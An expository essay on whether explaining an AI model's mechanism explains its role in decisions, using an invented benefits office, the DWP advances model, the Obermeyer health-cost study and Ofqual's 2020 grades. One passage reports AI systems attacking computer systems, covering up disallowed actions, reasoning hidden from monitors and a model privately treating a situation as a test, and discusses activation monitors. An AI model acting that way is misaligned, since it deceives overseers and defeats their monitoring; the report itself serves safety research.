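# Whether explaining how an AI model works is enough to explain its role in decisions

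## What lies between a model's output and a decision?

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of computer models understandable to people. A model is a trained program that turns inputs into an output, such as a score, a label, a text or an action. Banks use models to rate loan applicants, hospitals use them to warn of sepsis, and welfare agencies use them to pick out claims that may be false. In most such settings, the decision also depends on the people who chose what the model should predict, the people who read its output, and the organisation's rules for what happens next. An explanation of the output can therefore leave much of the decision unexplained, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

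Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, trace the wish for explanations of AI to the expert systems of the 1970s, which followed hand-written rules. Interest later faded, and Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes its return more than thirty years after the early work. By then models learned their behaviour from data, and their workings could involve millions of interdependent values, which is why people call them black boxes. Researchers often argued that users would not adopt a system they could not understand. Browne and Swift think adoption has little to do with the present need, because the growth is in systems that banks, courts and other institutions apply to people. These people want somebody to answer for the outcome, as well as some insight into the computation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019)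 distinguishes a builder, who may ask whether the system works as intended, from a person subject to it, who may ask "Am I being treated fairly?"

### A benefits office

In an invented case, a city benefits office pays emergency grants to households that cannot cover their rent. It receives more applications than its staff can read closely, so it buys a model from a software company. The model gives each application a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that look more like past applications in which investigators found something wrong. If the score is 0.5 or lower, a clerk makes routine checks and pays. If it is higher, the application goes to an investigator, who sees the score and the main factors behind it, reads the file, and approves or refuses. One applicant has moved house twice in a year, and her income varies from month to month. Her application scores 0.62, and the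 investigator refuses it.

The office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own decisions. The software company is the developer. The decision procedure is everything between the woman's case and its outcome: the data, the model, the threshold of 0.5, the staff, the office's rules and the appeal.

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a similar arrangement for advances on Universal Credit, a state benefit. An advance is a repayable sum for people waiting for their first regular payment. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, describes a tool that gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. According to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, an employee then looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP lists its Integrated Risk and Intelligence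 Service as the team responsible in the tool's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

In the invented office, other people had made several choices that affect the applicant's case before she filled in a form. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) divides such a procedure into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and puts the definition of the problem under commissioning. At that stage, the office chose what the model would predict, called its target. The head of the office wanted to know which applications were false. The office has no record of that, but it does have the findings of past investigators, so the head and the software company agreed to predict whether an investigator would record an irregularity.

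That target is a proxy for what the office cares about, and the two differ in ways that could affect her. The target counts an honest mistake on a form the same as a lie. Investigators will also have recorded more irregularities in households they checked often than in households they left alone. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) raises a similar worry about child-welfare screening, where a model may simply flag the families who have the most contact with social services. In health care, medical costs sometimes stand in for health outcomes, according to *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022). An accuracy test will miss these differences if it measures the model against the same proxy. At this point the office could also have asked whether it needed an explainable model at all, a question that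 *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) adds to the commissioning stage.

The decision also depends on the threshold applied to the model's score, which the head of the office set at 0.5 because that sends the investigators about as many files as they can read. At 0.4, the investigators would probably catch more false claims, but more honest applicants would wait. At 0.7, the woman would have received her money after a routine check, even with the same model, inputs and score.

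The investigator reads the score and may overrule it. If he approves an application that scored above 0.5, he has to write down why, so disagreeing with the model takes more work than agreeing with it. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rule that the Austrian employment agency planned for a model that scored job-seekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors could change the group to which the system assigned a job-seeker if they gave a reason. The agency put the system on hold in 2021 over privacy objections and never used it live.

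If the woman appeals, a panel of officials who had no part in the refusal reads her file and the investigator's reasons. The panel can reverse the refusal, but it cannot change the threshold or the target, and she has nowhere to complain about either. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a general imbalance in which decision-makers can act on a model's recommendation as they see fit, while the people they decide about can only respond, appeal or contest.

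Cobbe and colleagues go further and argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purposes it serves or in mistaken assumptions about its use. They reason from the nature of such procedures and do not count cases, so "often" is their judgement. In the invented office, for example, a badly chosen target or threshold would do harm even if the software ran perfectly.

### Four things to explain

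The applicant receives a letter of refusal and asks for an explanation. She could mean any of these:

- Why did the model give my application 0.62?
- How does the model work in general?
- Why did the office refuse me?
- Why does the office use a model for this at all?

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the *explanandum*, and each of her questions has a different one. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, wants people who ask for an explanation to specify the explanandum, because a developer hunting for a bug and a person wondering what happens to their data need different things. Explainable AI methods mostly deal with the score and the model. Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that the field in effect calls for accounts of how a trained model functions in general, or of how it behaved in a particular case.

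Suppose the office can answer all four questions well. The score was 0.62 mainly because of the two changes of address and the uneven income. (A feature attribution would show how much each input contributed to the score, and a counterfactual explanation would show her what change in the inputs would have brought it below 0.5.) In general, the model combines thirty facts about an application, with weights that reflect how often each fact accompanied an irregularity in the old files. The office refused her because the name on her tenancy agreement did not match the name on her bank statement, and she had not replied to a letter about it. The office uses a model because its staff cannot read every file closely and because, in a trial, the model found more irregular applications than random checks did.

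She could receive any one of these answers and learn nothing about the rest. Miller's survey of the psychology and philosophy of explanation helps to show why. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else, and Miller calls that alternative a foil. The addresses and the income explain why the score was 0.62 and not 0.45. They do little to explain why the investigator refused instead of approving, since every file on his desk scored above 0.5, including the files he approved. The mismatched names explain the refusal, but they can't account for the score because the model never received the tenancy agreement. If the investigator refused partly because a score of 0.62 alarmed him, an explanation of the refusal that mentions only the names is incomplete.

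DWP's figures show the same separation between being flagged and being refused. Trendall reports that the department found its advances model was more likely to refer requests from non-UK nationals than from UK nationals, but that staff were equally likely to reject the requests that reached them from either group. Somebody who wanted to know why non-UK nationals faced more checks would have to look at the model and its data, not at the staff's decisions.

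The question about using a model at all also has a foil, which is what the office would do without one. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this. In many agencies, it would be manual rules that put some categories of people ahead of others. The benefits office might check files at random or hire more investigators. A list of the model's weights does not help anyone choose between these options.

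In Britain this question has become a public dispute, and publishing the program's code would not settle it. According to Trendall, auditors reported in 2020 that online applications for advances had attracted a suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims, worth between £98m and £147m, in about eighteen months. The model was part of the response. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says the model directly saved less than £5m over three years, from about 7,000 flagged requests that staff then rejected. DWP paid out 1.4m advances in 2024–25 alone. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a charity, says these results raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. A DWP spokesperson calls the model "three times better at identifying fraud risk". In its fairness assessment, DWP weighs the scale of the fraud, the safeguards and any delay to payments, and considers whether the model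 remains a "reasonable and proportionate" control.

There is some evidence that people outside the field ask about all of these things. Schmude and colleagues gave 24 participants, among them job-seekers, personnel counsellors and retired people, a system to vote on, either the Austrian job-seeker score or a wristband that detects falls. The participants asked whatever they liked for fifteen minutes, then had another fifteen with a list of typical questions about AI in front of them. They asked 69 questions about context, such as why anyone wanted to deploy the system and who was responsible for it, 89 about how people would use it, 43 about data and 187 about the system's specifications. The large number of questions about specifications suggests strong interest in how the systems work, but participants asked many of them only after seeing the list, which came from AI developers and designers.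 They asked others unprompted, such as which facts about a job-seeker went into the score. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked whether there was a right of appeal. Because the study had so few participants, and they were voting on a system rather than contesting a refusal, it is better evidence of the range of questions than of how common each one is.

### Two senses of "role"

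A model's "role" in a decision can be causal or social. Its causal role is how much its output changes the outcome. We can test this by changing only the score in the woman's case. At 0.45, a clerk would have paid her, so the output made a difference even though the investigator gave the mismatched names as his reason. At 0.9, her file would have gone to the same investigator, and the result would depend on how much a high score sways him. The output can therefore affect both whether her file reaches him and how he reads it.

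A social role is a position defined by what others expect, permit and require of whoever or whatever fills it. Before the office bought the model, a senior clerk may have sorted the applications. Colleagues expected the clerk to know the rules, treat like cases alike and speak up when unsure. The clerk could send an application to an investigator but could not reject it. The model now fills that position, and it is not obvious which of the old expectations still apply. Yao defines a model's social role through such expectations, and distinguishes whether the model works as designed from whether a model with that design can satisfactorily fill the role people have given it. Yao concedes that the expectations are seldom explicit and that the existing ways of determining who is suitable for a role were designed for humans.

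Both senses of a model's role, its official position and its actual effect, matter to whether an account of the mechanism is enough, and one is a poor guide to the other. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers could consult a tool that suggested a programme for each job-seeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so it had hardly any effect despite its position as an adviser. The reverse could happen in the benefits office if the model's official job were only to sort the files but the investigators refused nearly everything it sent them.

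Public bodies tend to describe their models in the social sense. In October 2026 a British MP asked how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, and what proportion were upheld. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no referral figures. The advances model does send requests to an employee for review, so much depends on what "directly" means and what counts as an investigation. A month later the department was testing another model to select Universal Credit claims for review, and it said that staff would make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Yao, drawing on Kieron O'Hara, similarly argues that models in general have no decision-making power of their own,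 and that administrators choose how to act on what they produce. That may be true of DWP's staff, but it doesn't tell us how many claimants would have received a different decision if the score had been different.

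## What does an explanation of a model's mechanism show?

When the refused applicant asks why the model gave her 0.62, or how the model works in general, she is asking about a mechanism. On an account in the philosophy of science associated with Carl Craver, who wrote mainly about neuroscience, a mechanistic explanation names the parts of a system, what each part does, and how they are organised to produce the behaviour in question. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this account to neural networks and add that mechanisms sit inside other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a single step in an explanation of how a brain area works, but someone who studies ion channels can break it into smaller parts. Researchers choose the level that suits their purpose, so Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division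 into parts.

James Woodward, another philosopher of science, proposes that one thing causes another if somebody could change the second by changing the first. This test requires no knowledge of the system's parts. If changing one entry on an application lowers the score, that entry was a cause of the score, even if nobody can follow the computation in between. Most methods in explainable AI are designed to find causes in roughly this sense, and only a few are designed to give the fuller account that Craver describes. Yao calls accounts of a system's workings "diagnostic explanations".

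### A model with nothing hidden

Suppose the benefits office replaces its thirty-fact model with one that uses only three facts. The new model starts at −2.0. It adds 1.2 if the applicant has missed an appointment, 0.9 if she once failed to declare a bank account, and 0.5 if she shares an address with another claimant. The total is in log-odds, a scale on which zero means an even chance and separate pieces of evidence add up. The model converts a total L into a probability using 1 / (1 + e^−L). The office still flags anyone whose probability is above 0.5, which means a total above zero.

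One applicant has missed an appointment and has an earlier undeclared account. Her total is −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.1, which gives a probability of about 0.52, so the office flags her. Without the missed appointment, her total would be −1.1, which gives a probability of about 0.25, and she would go to a clerk for routine checks. The missed appointment therefore passes Woodward's test as a cause of the flag. So does the undeclared account, since without it the probability would be 0.31.

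Only eight kinds of applicant are possible, so we can write out everything the model does:

| Facts on file | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Shared address | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Undeclared account | −1.1 | 0.25 |
| Missed appointment | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| Undeclared account and shared address | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Missed appointment and shared address | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Missed appointment and undeclared account | 0.1 | 0.52 |
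| All three | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The whole computation is visible, and the table shows more clearly than the weights that the office flags only people who have both a missed appointment and an undeclared account. A shared address raises the score but never changes who gets flagged at the current threshold. If the head of the office lowered the threshold to 0.4, a shared address could get someone flagged, because people with a missed appointment and a shared address score 0.43. Whether a shared address affects anybody's case thus depends on the threshold, which is not part of the model.

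Much is still unexplained. The applicant may have missed her appointment because she was in hospital or because the letter went to her old flat, but the model has no input for the reason. The weight of 1.2 comes from old files in which investigators found more irregularities among people who had missed appointments. It does not show whether missing an appointment has anything to do with making a false claim. The arithmetic also cannot explain why the office chose these three facts, how the investigator will interpret her file, or why the office uses a model at all.

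In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in credit scoring, between the question "why did the system deny me credit" and the question of why the applicant is not creditworthy. They observe that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble distinguishing the two. A model can predict well from facts that correlate with an outcome without causing it, but an applicant who reads "missed appointment: +1.2" may still take it as a finding about what dishonest people do.

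### Larger models

Few models in use are as small as this one. An office can still choose a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree, which serves as its own explanation. But models quickly become hard to read as they grow. A deep decision tree consists of simple steps but can be too large for anyone to take in. For models that nobody can read, researchers have developed methods that study them from the outside.

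SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. We can work it out for the flagged applicant by comparing her with someone who has none of the three facts on file. Her probability is 0.525 and the other person's is 0.119, so the difference to divide between the missed appointment and the undeclared account is 0.406. Adding the missed appointment first raises the probability by 0.191, while adding it after the account raises it by 0.275. The missed appointment's share is the average of the two, 0.233, and the account gets the remaining 0.173. With thirty yes-or-no facts there would be more than a billion combinations, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Another method, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model for cases close to the one in question.

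The flagged applicant has two correct counterfactual explanations, "if you had not missed the appointment" and "if you had declared the account". Such explanations are often easier to use than attributions. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected borrower who receives a list of the top 100 features when all she needed to know was that another $200 of income would have got her the loan. But in the benefits case, both counterfactuals concern the past, so they show the applicant what mattered but give her nothing she can act on.

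The two methods can appear to disagree. For somebody with all three facts on file, SHAP would attribute part of the score to the shared address. A counterfactual explanation of the flag would leave the address out, because removing it would not change the flag. Both are correct, since SHAP explains the score and the counterfactual explains the flag, but a person who received both without being told this would reasonably be confused.

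Unlike either of these methods, research in mechanistic interpretability describes the parts of a model. It mostly studies neural networks, whose internal structure develops in training without anyone designing it. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes how Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers first generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron in the early layers, then sorted the neurons into families by what they responded to. Some responded to curves. To find out how, the team followed the connections from these neurons back towards the input and found a circuit, a group of neurons that work together, which spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). In this circuit, neurons that detect simple edge patterns feed neurons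 that detect lines, which feed neurons that detect curves.

Olah's team also considered whether the neurons might respond to particular curved objects rather than to curves in general. They tested the neurons with artificial images and found that changing the colour and fill did not affect the responses. Finally, one team member set the weights of a new network by hand, following the structure they thought they had found. The new network responded to the test images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test of the explanation, since a wrong explanation would probably have failed it.

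### Questions that the mechanism can settle

Some disputes about a decision, most clearly those caused by bugs, can be settled by examining the model. If the benefits office held the same undeclared account in two databases and the model counted it twice, the applicant's total would be 1.0 and her probability 0.73. Anyone who saw the terms of the sum would notice that 0.9 had been added twice.

An explanation can also show that a model relies on something it should not use. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh recall in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that Amazon withdrew a recruiting tool because it marked down CVs containing words such as "women's". In an experiment with real $10,000 loans, *Preference for Explainable AI* found that people acting as loan officers overrode the model more often when explanations showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. However, participants whose bonuses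 depended on repayment tended to avoid the explanations.

Someone who knows how a model works can also catch a false account of its computation. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that cites "employment stability" to a rejected applicant when its model has no such input. In another example, the bank tells the applicant that she would have received the loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request. It doesn't tell her that she would also have received it if she had been a man. That explanation is accurate, and only someone with fuller access to the model could tell what was missing.

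Finally, people can check a model against its specification. If the benefits office had specified that a shared address must never decide whether someone gets flagged, the table above would prove that the small model complies at a threshold of 0.5. Nobody can list every possible input to a large neural network, so any claim that it meets its specification is based on tests of some inputs or on an understanding of how it works inside.

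### Is a complete account necessary for safety?

Kästner and Crook argue that making AI systems safe requires understanding a network's functional organisation as a whole. They describe most explainable AI as divide and conquer, in which researchers match one method to one audience and one purpose. This can serve a borrower who wants to know what to change. But safety depends partly on what a system will do with inputs that nobody has tried, and there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Kästner and Crook argue that separate attributions and counterfactuals, however many researchers collect, won't explain how the whole network is organised.

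Kästner and Crook illustrate the point with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method would have highlighted the label without explaining why it counted for more than the fruit. Researchers also found neurons in the network that respond to both images and written words, which allowed them to explain the mistake and predict similar ones. Kästner and Crook ask the reader to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

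They anticipate the objection that large networks are too complex to explain this way. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters. They reply that researchers look for patterns that recur across many parameters, that a fairly abstract description may be enough, and that findings about one model may apply to others. They accept that this work is expensive and may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high. They also concede that it cannot predict every effect of using a model in a particular social setting, though they expect it to do better than separate explanations.

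Their case against relying on separate explanations is convincing, but it is less clear that anyone can supply the alternative, since their fullest example covers only how an image classifier detects curves. Two of the leading company teams have since moved away from complete explanations as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully through their component parts, but over the past year it has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months.

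Lindsey considers it urgent to explain how models work, partly because people who oversee language models have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before answering, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found this with Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey's other reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so investigators want to know what was going on inside them at the time.

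Some newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, and a second model to rebuild those numbers from the description alone. If the result is close to the original numbers, the description must have carried much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found signs that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output did not mention this. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

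These developments undermine only part of Kästner and Crook's argument. A complete account of a model might still be the best protection against surprises, but nobody has one for the large language models now in use. Auditors are getting useful safety evidence from incomplete accounts, which counts against the view that only a complete account is enough.

### Explanations that are wrong

The benefits table is exact because the model is small. Explanations of larger models are usually approximations produced by separate software, and they can be unfaithful, meaning they misdescribe what the model does. They can also be unstable. Martens and colleagues point out that SHAP may identify different features as important when it is run twice on the same model and case, with a different random sample each time. An applicant who received two different lists would have good reason to distrust both.

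Fahimi and colleagues cite research showing that explanations can be less faithful for some groups of people than for others, and that developers can manipulate explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. A deployer may therefore pass on someone else's mistake or deception in good faith.

The newer tools for neural networks also have faithfulness problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their tool's training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward a true or readable description, so they checked their audit findings by independent methods. In preliminary notes in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe repairs to another tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Noisy measurements had been corrupting its results. The new version fixes this and filters out spurious words.

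Even an accurate readout can mislead someone who assumes that a model uses all the information it contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool can detect a user's gender or occupation where the model could infer it from context. If a benefits office used a language model to read applications, a similar tool might show that the model had inferred an applicant's gender from a form that never asked for it. This would be worrying, but it would not prove that gender affected the result. Testing that would require changing the information, inside the network or in the form, and seeing whether the output changed, as Woodward's test requires.

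### Finding bias with an explanation

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people find out whether a model is biased. Fahimi and colleagues examined this hope in a paper for AIES 2025, a conference on AI and ethics, using two invented letters based on SHAP. In the first, a technology company tells a rejected applicant the three facts that counted most: she had less than three years' experience in the sector, she went to an all-female college, and she had no coding experience in Java. The college obviously stands in for her gender.

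The second letter comes from a bank that has refused a loan. The main factors are that the customer opened her oldest account ten years ago, has four credit cards, and has no real estate loan. Having no real estate loan can also stand in for gender, because past discrimination has left women and men with unequal shares of property. The letter gives no indication of this, so even if the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model, the customer will miss the connection unless she already knows about the property gap.

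Fahimi and colleagues say the remedies differ too. The company could train its model on a more balanced set of CVs. The bank's model reflects a real inequality in who owns property, which they think calls for change in society, though they add that finding such a bias may also be a reason not to use the system. They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain, since the company's CVs could equally reflect an unequal job market accurately. They show what a reader would need to know to spot a bias, but their paper is a conceptual argument with no participants, so it doesn't measure how many readers know it.

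Experiments have begun to address that question. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues consider it unclear whether heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, help people recognise bias in face recognition systems. For parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) uses a visual explanation that shows the model's bias directly, so that people don't have to infer it from a list of features.

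Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a dashboard that compares results across groups. They invented 10,000 job candidates, built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency, and used a simple program to match the candidates to vacancies. Then they asked 35 human-resources employees and 35 job-seekers to find the group that fared worst. Most succeeded, and those who spent longer on the task did better. Their grasp of the fairness measures on the screen was much weaker. The median score on a test of understanding was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. People who had seen the measures before tended to feel they understood them, whether or not they scored well.

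The study suggests that people can find a disadvantaged group without understanding much about how fairness is measured, as long as they can see how whole groups fare. It did not compare the dashboard with explanations of individual outputs, so it cannot show which works better. But even a letter that perfectly explained an applicant's score of 0.52 would not show her how often the office flags people like her.

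## Can a model work as designed and still be unfit for its role?

An auditor who examined the benefits office's three-fact model might find nothing wrong with it. The weights match the specification, the arithmetic is correct, and the applicant who scored 0.52 received an accurate account of her score. Engineers call this verification, checking that a system matches its specification, and distinguish it from validation, checking that the system meets the need it was built to meet. The office wanted to stop paying false claims without delaying rent money for honest households. To find out whether the model helps with that, the auditor would have to investigate a sample of flagged and unflagged applicants and see whose claims were false.

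Car makers face the same problem with automated driving. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. For example, the camera and software may both work as specified, yet the car may fail to brake because its designers never considered low sun on a wet road.

A model in a decision procedure can similarly fail in three ways. It may depart from its design, as the benefits model would if it counted the same undeclared account twice. It may follow a design that doesn't serve the purpose. For example, a model that predicts what investigators will record will miss the kinds of false claim that investigators miss. Or it may serve its purpose but have a role it should not have. Suppose the model found false claims more accurately than any clerk, and the office let it refuse emergency grants outright, with nobody for the applicant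 to talk to. Many people would object, and making the model more accurate would not address their objection.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that debates about AI policy tend to assume that systems work, when many do not work even as designed. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues describe a sepsis warning tool that the health-software company Epic released in 2017. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. By 2021, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool, but independent researchers measured its accuracy at 0.63. Epic later stopped selling that version. A doctor could have received a correct explanation of how the tool produced each warning without learning how often the warnings were wrong.

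### Measuring one thing and deciding about another

Validation is difficult when nobody can observe what the decision is about. Social scientists have long had this problem with qualities such as intelligence, and discuss it as a question of validity. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and colleagues apply the idea to predictive models. They define a measure or model as valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. They treat validity as a condition for fairness, since it makes little sense to ask whether a model distributes scores fairly before knowing what the scores measure.

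Coston and colleagues sort the threats to validity by where the mismatch lies. The target may be a poor proxy for the concept, as in the benefits office. The inputs may have no plausible connection to the target, as they argue is the case with attempts to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The people in the data may differ from the people the model will score. For example, a lender has no record of whether the applicants it turned away would have defaulted.

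They also describe several tests of validity, which differ in strength. The weakest is whether the measure looks sensible on its face. A stronger test is whether the scores predict a related event that the developer did not use in training. The developers of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, trained it to predict whether a child would be removed from home. They then found that children with high scores were also more likely to go to hospital with an injury, and took this as evidence that removal was a reasonable stand-in for harm.

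Coston and colleagues propose that an agency begin by imagining an oracle that can answer any question about the future. A child-welfare office might ask it whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The office would then look at the outcomes in its files, such as a second call to the hotline, and ask for which families these are likely to differ from the oracle's answer. For example, neighbours and teachers may report poor families more readily, whatever the child's true risk. The proposal is a sketch that Coston and colleagues had not yet tried out with agencies, but the developers of a widely used health-care model needed to ask the same question about where their measure differed from the concept it stood for.

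### A health-care model that predicted costs

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial models to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these models in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They cite industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year.

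The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They could also see how the model worked, which outsiders rarely can. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures, age, sex and past costs, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

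The model predicted cost well for both groups, so an auditor checking it against its specification would have passed it. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' medical records. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from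 17.7% to 46.5%.

The model predicted the cost of care, which was the wrong target for judging how ill patients were. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because unequal access to care and unequal treatment meant that less was spent on them. Even an accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate how ill Black patients were. A feature attribution for one patient would have listed diagnoses, prescriptions and past bills, all reasonable inputs for such a model, and would not have revealed this problem.

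To explain the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues needed both a fact about the model's design, namely what the developer had trained it to predict, and health records from outside the model. They stress that researchers who cannot see a model's objective and training data can only guess at why a disparity arises.

Cost had seemed a reasonable choice. The programmes exist partly to save money, sicker people do cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the accuracy of ten leading models by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional test of validity as a stand-in for need. That seems right for a test that measures the correlation between cost and need across all patients. Coston and colleagues recommend asking which groups the proxy fits badly, which would have been more likely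 to expose the problem.

Specifying a better training target removed most of the bias. When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The researchers conclude that biases of this sort are fixable, and their result is the best evidence that an unfit model is merely a badly specified one.

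Some of the problem would have remained even if the reduction had been complete. Hospitals want to find the patients who will benefit most from the programme, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, but a very ill patient may have a condition that extra appointments cannot help. To predict benefit, a developer would need to know how similar patients fare with and without the programme, which ordinary claims data don't show. The choice of target is also a judgement about what the programme is for. In another experiment, the researchers trained three models in the same way on total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, but the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1%, 21.0% and 26.7% respectively. No accuracy test could settle which target was right. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything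 but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to examine the choice of inputs, which developers still have to make even with the right target.

Doctors in the programme did little to make up for the model's mistake. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

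### The exam grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had to find another way to award A levels, which universities use to choose students, and GCSEs, which pupils take at about sixteen. It asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

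Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report of more than 300 pages, explains that the teachers' grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest at A level, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. Teachers told interviewers that they had mostly predicted how a student would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, which was unfair to students whose teachers had been strict. Ofqual therefore tested several statistical models on earlier years' results and chose one that predicted well, did not systematically affect protected groups, and was easy to explain to schools.

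The model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject from the school's past results, adjusted for how this year's students had done in earlier exams. The exam boards then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them. Suppose a school enters 20 students for history, and its teachers propose five A* grades but the model predicts two. The two top-ranked students get an A*, and the third gets an A at best, however good her essays were.

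In Ofqual's tests, the model placed more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested. Ofqual compared this with the consistency of ordinary exam marking, and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. In the final awards, 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's grade.

The Guardian reported that the process had lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher assessments at A level and raised only 2.2%. About 3.5% of assessments, or some 25,000, fell by two grades or more. These figures and Ofqual's are both correct, because Ofqual's measure treated a one-grade difference as a success, but a student can lose a university place over one grade. According to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020), the government announced four days after results day that students would receive their teachers'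 grades. FE News' *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020* (2020) adds that students could keep the model's grade if it was higher.

The model's workings were public, and outsiders could see what was wrong with the grades. Some of the criticism was technical. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Tom Fincham Haines of the University of Bath found several fundamental mistakes in the design and implementation. Professor Constantinides objected that a single grade did not show how uncertain the estimate was. Ofqual had recognised that no statistical model could grade very small groups reliably, so where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting earlier years, the model gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades. This was statistically sensible, but it made a student in a small class more likely to keep a generous grade than an equally good student in a large one.

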